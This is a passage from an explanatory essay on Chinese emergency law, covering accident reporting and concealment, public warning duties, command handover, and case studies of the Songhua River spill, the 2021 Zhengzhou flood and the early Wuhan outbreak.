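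The inference works because officials cannot control accidents precisely. Suppose a province can expect about 1,000 accidental deaths a year. If the deaths were independent, chance alone would typically move the total by about 30 in either direction (√1,000 ≈ 32). Totals of 995 and 1,005 should then be almost equally common, whatever the province's level of safety. If the ceiling is 1,000 and many provinces report 995 while very few report 1,005, somebody has probably adjusted the count.

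Officials close to the ceiling in December could produce part of such a gap honestly, by closing mines or stopping construction until the new year. That would save lives and protect their promotions. But accidents on the roads and in small workshops are harder to prevent this way, and the break appeared in every category. The discontinuity does not show how officials altered the figures. They might have concealed deaths, moved them to another category or recorded them in the following year.

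The programme may also have done some good. Fisman and Wang found that accidental deaths fell further in provinces that also gave city officials incentives for safety, and they suggest that incentives at different levels of government reinforce one another. City officials may have made workplaces safer, but the same incentives also gave them a stronger motive to report fewer deaths. In an interview with the American Economic Association, Fisman said that anyone who designs such targets should expect both responses.

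This study uses annual totals for whole provinces, so it is only indirect evidence about the grading thresholds for single accidents. An accident with ten deaths is graded "major", so the motive for hiding a tenth death is clear enough, but the study cannot show how often this happens. A direct test would compare the number of accidents with nine recorded deaths to the number with ten. An excess of nines would suggest that officials or firms had hidden a death. The test needs many years of data because major accidents are now rare.

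### Have inspections and online systems improved reporting?

The government argues that closer supervision has made concealment harder. Central inspectors visit the provinces, electronic systems let information bypass local offices, and more people now risk punishment. The death-ceiling study describes a programme that began two decades before the revised law took effect, so it does not show how much concealment there is today.

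Official figures for 2025 give this case some support. Production accidents fell by 9.4 per cent and deaths by 7.7 per cent, according to 环球网. Departments found 87.7 major hazards per thousand inspections, up from 4.9 at the start of 2024. Firms found 53.4 per cent of the hazards themselves, up from 36.9 per cent, and internal reporting schemes received more than 12 million hazard reports.

The fall in deaths is weak evidence about reporting, because safer workplaces and better concealment would both produce it. The figures on hazards are more informative, because workplaces can hardly have become eighteen times as dangerous in about two years. Inspectors must be looking harder or recording more of what they see. But a hazard such as a faulty valve is much easier to report than a death, because it doesn't add to the death count and the firm can present finding it as a success. Many of the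 hazard reports also never left the firm.

Central inspections address the problem of local control more directly. GMT8 Press' *The initiation of the central safety production assessment inspection* (2026) reports that 24 central teams were to visit all 31 provincial-level regions and the Xinjiang Production and Construction Corps, a state organisation that runs its own towns and farms, from June 2026. From 10 June to 10 July, workers and the public could also report safety hazards to an office under the State Council by internet, telephone or letter, without going through the county.

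Publishing investigation reports may also discourage concealment. GMT8 Press reported that in February 2026 the emergency ministry told officials to publish accident reports in full and not to withdraw them a few days later. Relatives and colleagues can then check the published death toll against what they know, but only if there was an investigation.

Together, these measures have probably made it harder to hide a large industrial accident, but none of the figures measures concealment itself. To measure it, researchers would have to compare official counts with records that local officials do not control, such as insurance claims or hospital admissions.

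### What skip-level reporting costs

A county leader who bypasses the city and reports to the province still has to work for the city afterwards. His report will embarrass his superiors in front of the province if it proves false, and show that they were slow or unwilling to act if it proves correct. The confidentiality rule in Article 9 does little to protect him, because it covers people who make complaints, and a county government's report identifies its sender.

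Article 61 protects the report itself by forbidding the city to obstruct it, and officials who do so can be disciplined if the obstruction has consequences. Article 95 punishes officials who disobey a higher government's unified command of an emergency. A city that resents being bypassed might try to use this against the county, but the charge should fail because Article 17 expressly lets the county bypass the city and Article 61 bars the city from blocking the report.

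A poor assessment or a missed promotion a year later is much harder to challenge, because the city can always give another reason for it. How often this happens is unknown, but officials can fear it without having seen it happen. County leaders are therefore most likely to bypass the city when the incident is too large to hide or the news is already spreading, and by then the province may have heard from somebody else.

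## Who may warn the public

Reporting an incident to the province does not warn a county's residents. Article 64 of the NPC Standing Committee's 2024 law creates a separate duty to warn them. After a chemical spill on the Songhua River in 2005, the State Council heard about the accident by the following evening, but residents of Harbin, downstream, waited more than a week to learn why their city was about to cut off their water.

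### The wording of Article 64

The article covers natural disasters, accident disasters and public health incidents that "can be warned of" (可以预警的), a phrase the law does not define. Officials may have days of notice before a flood on a large river but none before an explosion. A new disease falls between the two, because doctors may see the first patients weeks before anyone can forecast how far it will spread.

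The duty begins when such an incident is about to happen or has become more likely, even if officials still think it improbable. Under a literal reading, a rise in the chance of a dam failure from one in a thousand to one in fifty would be enough. In practice, the standards for each warning colour determine how much danger justifies an alert.

Local governments at the county level and above, but not townships, "shall" (应当) then issue the alert, which makes warning an obligation. But they must act "according to the authority and procedures" (权限和程序) in the relevant laws, administrative regulations and State Council provisions. This phrase could mean that any county may warn the public unless another rule reserves the alert for a different body or, more narrowly, that a county may do so only if another rule gives it the authority.

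The difference matters most for a hazard that no rule mentions. The broader reading fits the article better, since a duty to warn of growing danger would be of little use if it did not cover unfamiliar dangers. A cautious official may still prefer the stricter reading, because Article 95 punishes failure to issue an alert "according to the rules", and if there is no rule he can argue that he did not break one. Wuhan's mayor made a similar point in January 2020, when he said he needed authorisation to disclose information about the outbreak.

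Ministry rules are not on the list of documents that can limit the power to warn the public, so a ministry should not be able to take that power away from counties by itself. But if the State Council has named a ministry to set the colour standards for a hazard, the ministry can nearly do so by leaving a level undefined, because a county can hardly issue an orange alert if orange has no definition.

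Article 64 does not require the government to get approval before issuing an alert. The government reports to the level above "at the same time" (同时) as it issues the alert, and any approval requirement comes from another rule.

The article names only governments as issuers, but the overall plan, as published by Xinhua, lets them authorise a department or a command body to issue alerts. A weather bureau with standing authorisation can publish a rainstorm alert without first asking the mayor. Under Article 20, an order from a command body has the same force as one from the government that created it, and that government is legally responsible for it.

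### What an alert contains and unlocks

An alert must give the type of incident, the warning level, the start time, the area at risk, the points to watch for, the measures to take, and who issued it and when. The colour of the warning level determines what the local government does next.

| Colour | Measures |
|---|---|
| Blue or yellow (Article 66) | Activate the emergency plan, gather and assess information, publish forecasts and safety advice, and give the public a contact line |
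| Orange or red (Article 67) | All of the above, and at least one further measure, such as putting rescuers on standby, preparing shelters and isolation sites, moving people out or closing dangerous places |
| Any colour (Article 68) | Monitor the market for important goods and secure supplies when needed; the State Council and provinces may also use their powers under the Price Law |

Official powers change most between yellow and orange alerts. Under a yellow alert, a county can advise people to leave a valley, but the power in Article 67 to move them requires an orange or red alert. The law grants no further powers under a red alert. Under the overall plan, authorities may also suspend classes, work, production and transport after a warning, when necessary and in accordance with law.

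Article 65 requires broadcasters, newspapers, online services and telecom operators to carry alerts promptly and free of charge. Article 66 also requires governments to "manage" reporting on the expected incident. Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) described the revised law as increasing both surveillance of the media and penalties for authorities that respond poorly. But Article 8 requires governments to support news coverage and media scrutiny. The same officials have to carry out Articles 8 and 66, and an official who dislikes a story can emphasize Article 66.

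Under Article 70, the government that issued an alert must adjust the colour as events develop. If facts show that the incident cannot happen or the danger has passed, the government must immediately cancel the alert and lift the measures.

### Forecasts, risk notices and information release

Officials also publish other messages about danger that do not open a warning period.

| Message | What it tells the public | Legal effect |
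|---|---|---|
| Statutory warning | A graded danger is close or has become more likely | Opens a warning period and unlocks protective measures |
| Forecast | What specialists expect to happen | None by itself, though it may justify a warning |
| Risk notice | A danger exists, often one below the lowest warning level | None by itself |
| Information release | What has happened and what officials are doing | Meets the duty to inform, but opens no warning period |

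Forecasts limit how early a warning can come. Li Hongyang (2026), in *China updates sandstorm alerts, lightning safety guidelines*, reports that a new national standard extended the lead time for sandstorm warnings to 24 hours because forecasting had improved. The standard also set four warning levels and included blowing and floating dust.

Article 7 requires governments and departments to promptly publish facts about an incident and their decisions on it. Under section 3.3.5 of the overall plan, local authorities first publish brief facts, then what they have verified and the measures they have taken. If a major or especially major incident causes heavy casualties or has a large social impact, the provincial Party committee and government, or the central department leading the response, releases the information. In a national response, the national headquarters releases it, or the Central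 Propaganda Department does so together with the lead department.

The authorities concerned should generally hold the first press conference within 24 hours. Xinhua's text does not specify when the 24 hours begin, and "generally" (一般情况下) allows exceptions. The deadline helps prevent prolonged silence, but 24 hours is far too long to wait for a warning about a gas leak. A county that waits for the province to speak at a press conference may be confusing the plan's rule on speakers with its own duty under Article 64 to warn people whom the incident may still reach. The rule covers information about an incident that has happened, and it does not suspend that duty.

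### Why social safety incidents carry no duty to warn

Article 69 requires local governments and departments to report a social safety incident upward, even before it happens, but no article requires them to issue an alert about one. The law does not give a reason, but the most likely one is that warning people about such an incident can change its course, whereas a storm warning does not affect the storm. An alert about a planned protest may advertise it, and one about a terrorist plot may tell the plotters that the police know. Social safety incidents also include financial shocks, and a public warning that a bank might fail could cause a run that makes it fail.

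These are good reasons for discretion, but they do not apply equally to every case. If police expect a knife attack at a railway station and cannot find the suspect, travellers would benefit from knowing. The general law leaves the decision to officials, who may also want to keep quiet about unrest because it reflects badly on them. Article 7 still requires them to publish information promptly, but it does not specify a warning colour, a trigger or what the information must include.

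An incident's classification therefore affects whether the public has a right to expect an alert. The overall plan classifies cybersecurity and data incidents as accident disasters, so this gap does not affect them. They also have their own warning rules.

### Who issues and approves alerts in Chongqing

Chongqing, a province-level municipality in south-western China, has local rules that specify the "authority and procedures" of Article 64. Its government issued the current version, *重庆市突发事件预警信息发布管理办法（修订）*, on 29 January 2026, replacing rules from 2011 and 2016. The city and district governments, or the departments and units they authorise, issue alerts through a single platform. Under Article 8 of the rules, the platform is only a channel and does not change who has authority. Under Article 15, the issuing body must review each alert, and nobody may publish one that lacks a required approval.

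An annex lists the issuers and approvers for each type of incident. They vary a good deal.

| Incident | Blue and yellow | Orange | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water supply failure | District departments | City water or urban management bureau | The same bureaus, after the city government approves |
| Large power cut | District government or a body it authorises | City government or a body it authorises | City government or a body it authorises |
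| Food safety incident | District government or a body it authorises | City market and health departments | City market and health departments |
| Public telecom network failure | Chongqing Communications Administration | Chongqing Communications Administration | The same body, after the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology in Beijing approves |
| Unexplained illness in a group (no blue level) | City or district health department | City or district health department | The same, but central approval if the alert crosses a provincial boundary |

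The approval rules are strictest for some of the most dangerous incidents, where delay does the most harm. But a city waiting for Beijing to approve a red alert about unexplained illness could lawfully issue an orange one first, if the facts met the orange standard. Under Article 67 of the national law, an orange alert would give the city the same powers to close places and move people as a red one.

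The annex treats known infectious diseases differently. The health and disease control departments analyse the danger and propose a warning to their own government. Going by the list alone, a health department therefore has more freedom to warn the public while an illness is unexplained than after doctors identify it as infectious.

Article 3 of the Chongqing rules provides only that officials "may" follow the same procedure for social safety incidents, and the annex names no issuer for these alerts. Article 26 allows an issuing body to arrange a temporary alert of a type not on the list and add the type afterwards, so the city can warn of a riot or an attack but does not have to.

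Chongqing's rules for warning other provinces are harder to reconcile with the national law. Under Article 13 of the local rules, news of an incident that may have a major domestic or international impact goes up level by level to the city government, which must approve before anyone notifies another province. Article 64 of the national law requires notice to neighbouring or connected areas at the same time as the alert. Under Article 29, the local rules give way to national law, but a duty officer following the Chongqing rules may well wait for approval. This delay could matter because Chongqing lies on the Yangtze, upstream of several provinces.

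### What the draft natural disasters law would change

A consultation draft of August 2026, *中华人民共和国自然灾害防治法（草案征求意见稿）*, would put parts of this system into a statute for natural disasters. It covers events with natural causes, so it would not govern a chemical spill. The draft is meant to bring together five functions, including the unified release of warnings and disaster information.

Article 46 of the draft keeps the reference to authority and procedures but expressly allows authorised departments and command bodies to issue alerts, a power that currently rests on the overall plan. Article 45 would let a department named by the State Council set the release procedures as well as the colour standards, so a ministry could add an approval step more easily than under the general law. Article 48 refers to the overall plan for measures such as suspending classes and production, which would give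 those measures firmer legal support.

The largest change is a ban on issuing public warnings without authorisation. Organisations that broke it could be fined 50,000 to 200,000 yuan, or up to 1 million yuan in especially serious cases, and individuals could be fined 2,000 to 50,000 yuan. The general law punishes false information but does not ban unauthorised warnings, which may be true.

A single source of alerts has advantages, because residents who receive conflicting flood warnings may obey none of them, and swindlers or attention-seekers can imitate an official alert. But the draft does not define a warning clearly enough to distinguish a fake official alert from a villager shouting that the hillside is moving. Article 101 of the Emergency Response Law might protect the villager, because it applies the ordinary rules on necessity to people who act to escape a present danger. An engineer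 who posted a calculation that a dam could fail next week would have a weaker claim, because the danger would not yet be present.

Under Article 57 of the draft, emergency departments would publish figures on disaster losses after sending them to their own government and to the higher-level emergency department. Major disasters would have to be reported to the State Council within one hour. The deadline should get news to Beijing faster, but having departments report to other officials first could delay its release to the public.

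### The Songhua River spill

On 13 November 2005, explosions at a petrochemical plant in Jilin province released an estimated 100 tonnes of benzene, aniline and nitrobenzene into the Songhua River. Harbin, the capital of neighbouring Heilongjiang province, drew water from the river for about 4 million people. *The Songhua River Spill* (2005), a field report by the United Nations Environment Programme, describes the movement of the pollution in detail, but its team relied on Chinese environmental officials for data and interviews and arrived only in the fourth week after the explosions.

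Officials reported the blast to their superiors fairly quickly. According to Yang Guoxin's case study *松花江苯污染案例*, Jilin's environment bureau informed the duty office of the State Environmental Protection Administration (SEPA), the national environment agency, five hours after the blast. SEPA told the State Council on the evening of 14 November, after one of its deputy heads insisted, and a vice-premier sent instructions the next morning. SEPA's head sent a team of experts but had proposed no countermeasures by 17 November. He resigned on 2 December.

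On 18 November SEPA ordered Heilongjiang to track the pollution, and the province began sampling that day at a point 163 kilometres upstream of Harbin. According to UNEP, the plume moved at 1 to 1.5 kilometres an hour, so it would take four and a half to seven days to cover that distance, which is more time than a city gets in most accidents. The peak reached Harbin on 25 November, when nitrobenzene was at more than 30 times the permitted level.

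Harbin's first public notice, on Monday 21 November, announced a four-day water cut from noon the next day for "water main maintenance and repair" (Li Fangchao, *Water stoppage in Harbin sparks panic buying*, 2005). An unnamed city official dismissed talk of contamination as "just a rumour". A second notice then mentioned the factory explosion and said polluted water might arrive. Li dates this notice to Monday afternoon, but China Daily's *Harbin cuts water supply for pollution fear* (2005) describes the admission as a U-turn on Tuesday. SEPA confirmed the contamination on Wednesday, ten days after the blast, according to RFE/RL's *Factory Blast Contaminates Major Chinese River* (2005).

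Few residents believed that the city would choose a freezing winter to repair its pipes. Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's journal, reports that rumours spread at once, including one that an earthquake was imminent. Shoppers emptied the supermarkets of drinks on Monday afternoon, and the wholesale price of one local brand of water doubled. A hospital administrator told Time that his hospital had used all the water left in its pipes and had no emergency store. An honest warning a few days earlier would have given him time to store some.

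Forney and Jakes' sources in *Behind a Chinese Cover up* said local leaders kept quiet because they feared for tourism and investment. Zhang Lijun, a deputy head of SEPA, defended the official handling of the news by saying "there are many ways to release information", as quoted in AsiaNews' *Harbin* (2005). Chinese state media, however, attacked the secrecy, though the newspapers named no culprits, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Chinese decry toxic coverup*.

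The false notice did not protect public order either. UNEP concluded that poor official communication and unverified media reports had caused some panic, and that communication improved later, when television carried the pollution readings every two hours as the plume passed through Harbin. China Daily found no panic buying on Tuesday like Monday's, but this does not show that the truth calmed shoppers. The newspaper's explanation was that the taps were still running, because the city had postponed the cut until midnight.

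Under the current law, Jilin would have had to notify Harbin if it issued an alert or judged that a major incident might follow. Harbin would have had to warn its own residents once the plume became a likely threat. An approval rule like Chongqing's would not have prevented the false notice, because Harbin's government itself issued it.

### False alarms and penalties

Early warnings will sometimes be wrong. Suppose a false alarm costs a city 10 million yuan in lost business, and a timely warning would prevent 200 million yuan of harm. The warning is worth issuing once the chance of the incident exceeds 5 per cent (10 ÷ 200). Most alarms issued near that threshold would prove false, but waiting until the incident was more likely than not would be much too late.

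Repeated false alarms reduce the benefit of a warning. If half the residents stop responding, the harm prevented falls to 100 million yuan and the threshold rises to 10 per cent. The colour scale helps because a city can start with a low-cost blue or yellow alert and move to orange as the evidence improves. Harbin could have told residents on 18 or 19 November to store water, days before it needed to close anything.

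When a danger will probably pass, however, an official takes less personal risk by staying silent. Article 95 provides for discipline when he fails to issue an alert or take warning measures on time, but only if the failure results in damage. If he issues an alert and nothing happens, the general law prescribes no specific penalty for an honest mistake, but he has still closed businesses and alarmed his superiors. Article 28 of the Chongqing rules also holds staff responsible for unauthorised alerts and for major errors through neglect of duty.

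Harbin's case also shows a weakness in the damage test. The city cut off the water before the plume arrived, so officials could argue that their failure to explain why poisoned nobody. Article 95 separately punishes the publication of false information that "had consequences", and the run on the shops might count as a consequence. That charge would probably be easier to prove than a failure to warn.

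For everyone else, Article 97 punishes making up and spreading false information about an emergency, or knowingly spreading it. Offenders may receive a formal warning even if the false information has no consequences. If the consequences are serious, a business can lose its licence. Article 102 adds public security penalties or prosecution where other laws apply. The knowledge requirement should protect a resident who passes on a mistaken report in good faith.

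The draft natural disasters law would widen the gap between the penalties for warning without authorisation and for failing to warn. A person who correctly warned the public without authorisation could be fined even if the warning did only good, while an official who failed to warn would be disciplined only if the failure had consequences.

Anyone who repeats an unofficial warning also depends on the authorities to judge it fairly. A Harbin resident who told neighbours that Monday that the river was carrying poison towards the city would have been right, but the city government was calling the claim a rumour.

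## Who takes command and when it passes to Beijing

A county that has reported an incident and warned its residents still has to run the rescue. It stays in command until a higher government takes over, usually the city or the province rather than the central government.

### Default command by grade

Section 3.3.3 of the overall plan assigns command according to the initial judgement of an incident's grade.

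| Grade | Who commands by default |
|---|---|
| General | County Party committee and government |
| Larger | City Party committee and government |
| Major | Provincial Party committee and government |
| Especially major | Provincial Party committee and government |

A province can remain in command of the response even when an emergency receives the top grade. Many people assume that command then passes automatically to Beijing, probably because section 2.1 has the Party Central Committee and the State Council make the decisions on especially major incidents. Commanding the response is a separate task. If an explosion kills 35 people, national leaders may decide to send specialist teams and supplies, while the provincial Party secretary and the governor direct the rescue.

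Upgrading an incident from larger to major therefore takes command away from the city. A further upgrade to especially major brings in national decision-makers but leaves the same people in command. These assignments apply only "in principle" (原则上), so a higher authority can depart from them.

Even the commander does not fully control everyone at the scene. All rescue forces must follow the on-site headquarters' directions on where to go and what to do, but each acts under its own prescribed chain of command. The army and the armed police take part under orders from the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. For example, a governor can ask a regiment to hold a dyke, but the regiment's officers command the troops.

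A September 2024 opinion from the general offices of the Party and the State Council makes each county's Party secretary and government head the "first responsible persons" for emergency management. It also calls for townships to receive legal powers to act first, so that they can start evacuating people before county officials arrive.

### How command moves up

Under Article 17 of the NPC Standing Committee's 2024 law, a county that cannot eliminate or effectively control serious harm must report this to a higher government, which must then act promptly and lead the response. The plan is looser and lets the next level up choose between commanding the response and supporting it. Because the law outranks the plan, a city should not be able to send only equipment, such as pumps, and leave an overwhelmed county in charge.

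Article 17 does not specify who decides that a county has lost control. Both county and city leaders may prefer to let the county struggle on with some help, because the county leader would otherwise have to admit his own failure and the city leader would become responsible for a response that is already going badly.

An incident can also move up because it crosses a boundary. Suppose a toxic cloud drifts from one county into another. If both counties belong to the same city, the city takes charge. If they are in different provinces, their only common superior is the State Council, but Article 18 also allows the governments one level above each affected area to share responsibility. For two counties, those are the two cities, so an incident on a provincial border need not reach Beijing. But the article does not specify which areas to count, and if officials count the provinces, the next level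 up is the State Council.

The plan also lets the affected areas respond jointly without a higher level of government in charge. Article 18 permits local governments to set up arrangements for working together, but still gives responsibility to a higher level. Two counties that rely on the plan alone might each wait for the other to act.

A central department takes over command only if a law or an administrative regulation gives it the task, and the overall plan is probably neither. For example, the plan gives the Ministry of Emergency Management a role in coordinating the response to industrial accidents, but that alone does not remove the province from command.

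Finally, the centre can step in on its own initiative. Under Article 19, the State Council can send a working group, which guides the local authorities but does not replace them, or set up a national command body, which takes responsibility for the response. The plan adds a forward headquarters near the scene, which also guides the work. The plan's only test for unified national command is "when necessary", so the centre may take over a small incident or leave a very large one to the province. The centre can use an existing national headquarters or create a new one, as it did for Covid-19 in January 2020.

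A national command body brings in officials, medical experts and rescue teams from other regions, allocates supplies and decides on requests from local authorities. It also manages relations between those authorities and central organisations in their area. This could matter at a plant whose managers answer to a state company in Beijing and see little reason to obey the county government.

The centre can use some powers without taking command. If an incident seriously disrupts the national economy, Article 75 lets the State Council, or a department it authorises, impose controls and secure people's basic needs.

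Neither the law nor the published plan requires a formal handover of command. Article 72 requires a government that activates a response to state what it covers, its level, its expected duration and the measures it involves, but does not expressly require the government to name the commander. There is also no rule for returning command to a lower government while the response continues. The safest course for a county is to keep acting until the higher government has clearly taken over, since Article 17 still makes the county responsible for incidents in its area.

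### Command bodies and their liability

Under Article 20, a command body's orders have the same force as those of the government that created it, so a county headquarters can close a road without a separate decree from the county government. Anyone who disobeys a lawful order can be told to comply, and faces administrative penalties if the disobedience has serious consequences.

The government is also liable for the orders, so if a flood headquarters requisitions a lorry and wrecks it, the owner can seek compensation from the county government, even after the headquarters has closed. Individual officials can be disciplined under Article 95 if they take unlawful measures that infringe people's rights to life and health.

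As a political check, Article 25 requires governments and their command bodies to promptly file their emergency orders with the standing committee of the people's congress at the same level, and to give it a special report when the emergency work ends. The orders do not need the committee's consent, so filing them cannot delay an evacuation, but it is also unlikely to stop a bad order in time.

Responsibility is less clear for a national command body. The law leaves it to the State Council, led by the premier, to create one, but the plan also involves the Party centre. The Party centre and the State Council jointly designate the body's leaders, and the plan does not require the premier to be one of them. Departments of the Central Military Commission also have seats on the body, which should make it easier to bring in troops.

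Article 20 makes the "people's government" that created the body liable, and the Party centre is not a government. The State Council alone would presumably be legally responsible for a joint body, even though it had not made the decision alone. A similar problem arises in a county, where the Party secretary jointly heads the headquarters but the government is liable for the headquarters' orders. The plan partly addresses this by making local Party and government leaders accountable under Party rules as well as state law.

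### The state of emergency

A red warning or a level I response does not put an area into a state of emergency (紧急状态), which has a much higher threshold under Article 103. An especially major incident must pose a major threat to life and property, national or public security, the environment or social order, and measures under existing laws and rules must have failed to remove the serious harm or to control or reduce it effectively.

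That last condition is hard to meet because ordinary measures already let a province shut down much of daily life without a state of emergency. Under Article 73, the government leading the response can restrict movement, seal off dangerous places, put areas under closed management and stop production.

Only the NPC Standing Committee or the State Council can decide to impose a state of emergency. Under China's constitution, the Standing Committee decides for the whole country or an entire province, and the State Council decides for part of a province. The president proclaims any state of emergency that the Standing Committee has decided on. Any extraordinary measures must follow existing law or new rules from the Standing Committee.

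Article 103 refers to an especially major incident that has occurred, so read literally, it does not cover a catastrophe that experts expect next week, however certain they are. Until it struck, the authorities would have to use the ordinary powers that come with a warning, such as evacuation and closure.

### The Zhengzhou flood of July 2021

The flood in Zhengzhou shows what can happen when the level of government in command does not act in time. A senior official from the State Council's investigation team explained its findings in Zhengzhou Daily's *国务院调查组相关负责人就河南郑州“7·20”特大暴雨灾害调查工作答记者问* (2022). The flood left 398 people dead or missing across Henan, 380 of them in Zhengzhou.

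The newspaper's edition of 21 July 2021 recorded the changes in response level as they happened. Together with the investigators' findings and the time of the first red alert, they give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 July, 21:59 | The city's weather bureau issues its first red rainstorm alert |
| 20 July, 11:00 | The city raises its flood response from level IV to level II |
| 20 July, 13:00–15:00 | Over 90 per cent of the deaths and disappearances in four hill cities occur |
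| 20 July, 16:01 | The weather bureau issues its fifth red alert |
| 20 July, 16:30 | The city raises its response to level I |
| 20 July, 20:00 | The national flood headquarters activates a level III response |
| 21 July, 03:00 | The national headquarters moves to level II and Henan province to level I |

Zhengzhou kept its emergency response at the lowest level for 13 hours after the first red alert, the highest warning. The paper's headline nevertheless presented the later rise of three levels in five and a half hours as fast. The city reached Level I 18 and a half hours after that first alert. By then the four hill cities, which Zhengzhou administers, had suffered most of their losses. Of their 251 dead or missing, at least 226 were lost during those two hours in the early afternoon.

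The sources differ slightly on when the city reached level I. Another report in the same edition put it at 16:00, and Caixin's *What the Deadly Zhengzhou Floods Teach Us* (2021) found the change on the city government's social media account at 17:00. The official notice and the investigators both give 16:30. Any of these times was too late for the hill cities.

According to the investigators, the city's leaders had assumed that rain in northern China would not be very heavy and that the main dangers were the Yellow River and the reservoirs. Yet even when Changzhuang reservoir developed a serious fault, the city failed to activate level I in time, though its own rules required it to.

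Nobody took overall command at the critical moment. Zhengzhou's leaders went out to separate trouble spots, but some ran into one another and others got stuck on the road. None stayed in the command centre, so they did not know the state of the whole city. The city also had four headquarters, for floods and droughts, urban flooding, weather disasters and geological disasters. The flood and drought headquarters alone had four offices under it. Article 19 of the current law still lets local governments create separate command bodies for different kinds of incident, so another city could divide command in the same way.

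The investigators called the flood an especially major natural disaster, a grade translated as "extraordinarily serious" in the State Council's English summary. But the central authorities left the local authorities in command that night. The national flood headquarters sent a working group to help them, and the emergency ministry's leaders held a video call with the heads of the provincial government. The national response began two levels below the city's and was still one level below it after being raised at 03:00.

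### Deaths that officials concealed

The investigators found that officials had concealed 139 of the dead and missing at different stages. The city, which had commanded the response, hid 75 of them, more than half. Counties hid 49, and townships and subdistricts hid 15.

Sixth Tone's *Officials ‘Deliberately’ Hid Deaths During Henan Floods, Report Finds* reports that, more than a week after the disaster, Zhengzhou had told its superiors of only 97 deaths. The provincial toll then rose from 99 to 302 in three days, according to Bloomberg's *China Says Local Officials Underreported Deaths in July Flood*. On 2 August, a State Council notice listed 292 dead and 47 missing in Zhengzhou.

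The final figure was 41 higher. Global Times' *Investigation report aimed at correcting mistakes behind Henan flood* (2022) says that investigators found the same number of unreported people, and that Zhengzhou and its counties concealed 116 missing people between 25 and 29 July. Since 41 and 116 add up to 157 rather than 139, the counts must overlap or measure different things.

The concealment came after the national headquarters had responded, so it probably had little effect on who took command. It protected the people who had commanded badly, at least for a while. Article 20 may make the government liable for its headquarters' orders, but in Zhengzhou the most visible consequences were for individuals. Xu Liyi, the city's Party secretary, later received a serious Party warning and a demotion, as did the mayor. Henan's authorities held 89 officials to account, and police arrested eight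 company employees.

### Whether an automatic trigger would have helped

The investigators criticised the gap between forecasts and action, and recommended numerical standards for issuing warnings and activating responses. They also wanted cities to enforce the "three suspensions" (三停) of gatherings, classes and business when the rules require them. The weather bureau had recommended these suspensions but could not order them. Caixin found no public record that the city had ordered them by the end of 20 July.

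If the first red alert had automatically activated level I, Zhengzhou would have had 15 hours before the worst period in the hill cities began. Officials could have moved villagers overnight and told people to stay at home in the morning. Even a rule that waited for a second red alert would have taken effect before noon. This is a strong case for an automatic trigger, because the city had a warning and didn't act on it.

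Raising the response level does not by itself evacuate anyone, though. When Zhengzhou went to level I, it told districts and counties to raise their own levels according to local conditions, so each still had to make its own decision. In Wangzongdian, a hill village where 23 people died or disappeared, investigators blamed late evacuation and unsuitable measures in the emergency plan, so activating the plan sooner would have helped less than improving it.

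Floodwater broke through the barriers at a metro train yard on Line 5 at about 18:00. The city had moved to level I an hour and a half earlier, but trains were still running, and fourteen people died. Local rules allowed the operator to suspend services in extreme weather, but sources in the metro system told Caixin that in practice the operator needed government approval. A trigger that stopped the trains, rather than only raising the response level, would probably have saved those passengers.

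The main drawback is false activations. Heavy rain is hard to forecast, and Xinmin Weekly (2021) put the accuracy of 24-hour rainstorm forecasts at 22 to 23 per cent even in the United States. It also reported that northern China has one or two regional rainstorms a year. If only 22 per cent of alerts proved correct, a city with two real storms a year would shut down about nine times (2 ÷ 0.22), seven of them unnecessarily.

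This is probably too pessimistic. Red alerts usually depend on much shorter forecasts, or on weather that has already arrived. Under guidance in Zhengzhou Daily on 27 June 2022, for example, forecasters issue a red alert for thunderstorm gales when they expect them within two hours, or when even stronger gales have begun and may continue. The accuracy figure may also count missed storms, not just false alarms. Several needless closures a year would still be expensive, especially for people who lose a day's wages, but some places with far more storms accept a close link between red alerts and level I responses. Caixin reports that Guangdong and Zhejiang, where typhoons are common, have rules similar to a 2018 Beijing regulation that allows the city to activate level I after a red alert. That regulation still leaves the final decision to the government.

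An automatic rule would also shift pressure from the mayor to the forecaster. The mayor could close the schools without defending a personal judgement, but the forecaster would know that a red alert shuts the city and might hesitate to issue one. A better arrangement would attach less disruptive measures to the first red alert, such as staffing the command centre and clearing the riverbanks, and require closures after a second alert or once measured rainfall reaches a set amount. Tunnels and metro lines could have their own water-level limits, at which the operator must stop traffic without asking the city.

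National rules have not gone that far. Under Article 66, a local government that issues even a blue alert must activate its emergency plan, but the article does not fix the response level. The 2025 plan requires authorities to activate a response once an incident has happened or they judge that one is about to, so activation before an incident depends on leaders' judgement, which failed in Zhengzhou.

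## What went wrong in Wuhan, December 2019 to January 2020

The city of Zhengzhou had a red alert and did not act on it. In Wuhan, eighteen months earlier, officials told residents until 20 January 2020 that there was no clear evidence that a new pneumonia was spreading between people. A hospital doctor had suspected that it was infectious on 27 December 2019. China's leader, Xi Jinping, had by his own account raised the outbreak with the Party's top body on 7 January.

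The fullest chronology is the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*, written for the United States Congress and last updated in May 2020. It relies on published reporting, much of it Chinese, and uses "reportedly" for its weaker claims. The Associated Press' *China didn't warn public of likely pandemic for 6 key days* describes leaked government documents that show some of what officials were doing in private.

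### From the first alarms to the first public notice

Nobody has established when the first patient fell ill. Chinese authorities told the World Health Organization (WHO) it was on 8 December, the date also given in *Timeline* (Xu, 2020). Doctors writing in *The Lancet* gave 1 December, and a Hong Kong newspaper found a case from 17 November in government data.

On 27 December Zhang Jixian, who ran the respiratory department of a provincial hospital in Wuhan, told her superiors that three members of one family had unexplained pneumonia. She later explained that three relatives were unlikely to have the same disease at once unless it was infectious. Her hospital notified the disease control centre of Jianghan district, where the Huanan seafood market is. A senior doctor at Wuhan Central Hospital said that a genomics company telephoned the same day to report that a patient there had a new coronavirus.

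The Wuhan Municipal Health Commission sent hospitals an "urgent notice" about the cases at 3:10 p.m. on 30 December, giving them 50 minutes to email their figures for the past week. At 6:50 p.m. it sent a second notice on how to manage the patients and where to report new ones. Someone leaked each notice online within 12 minutes.

Yicai, a state-owned financial news outlet, confirmed the leak the next morning by calling the commission's public hotline, and published its story at 10:16 a.m. A translation appeared on ProMED, an international mailing list on disease outbreaks, at 12:59 p.m., and WHO's headquarters learned of the outbreak from that post. The commission issued its first public statement 39 minutes after the ProMED post, reporting 27 cases, seven of them serious. It may have planned to publish anyway, but the timing suggests that the leak forced it to publish when it did.

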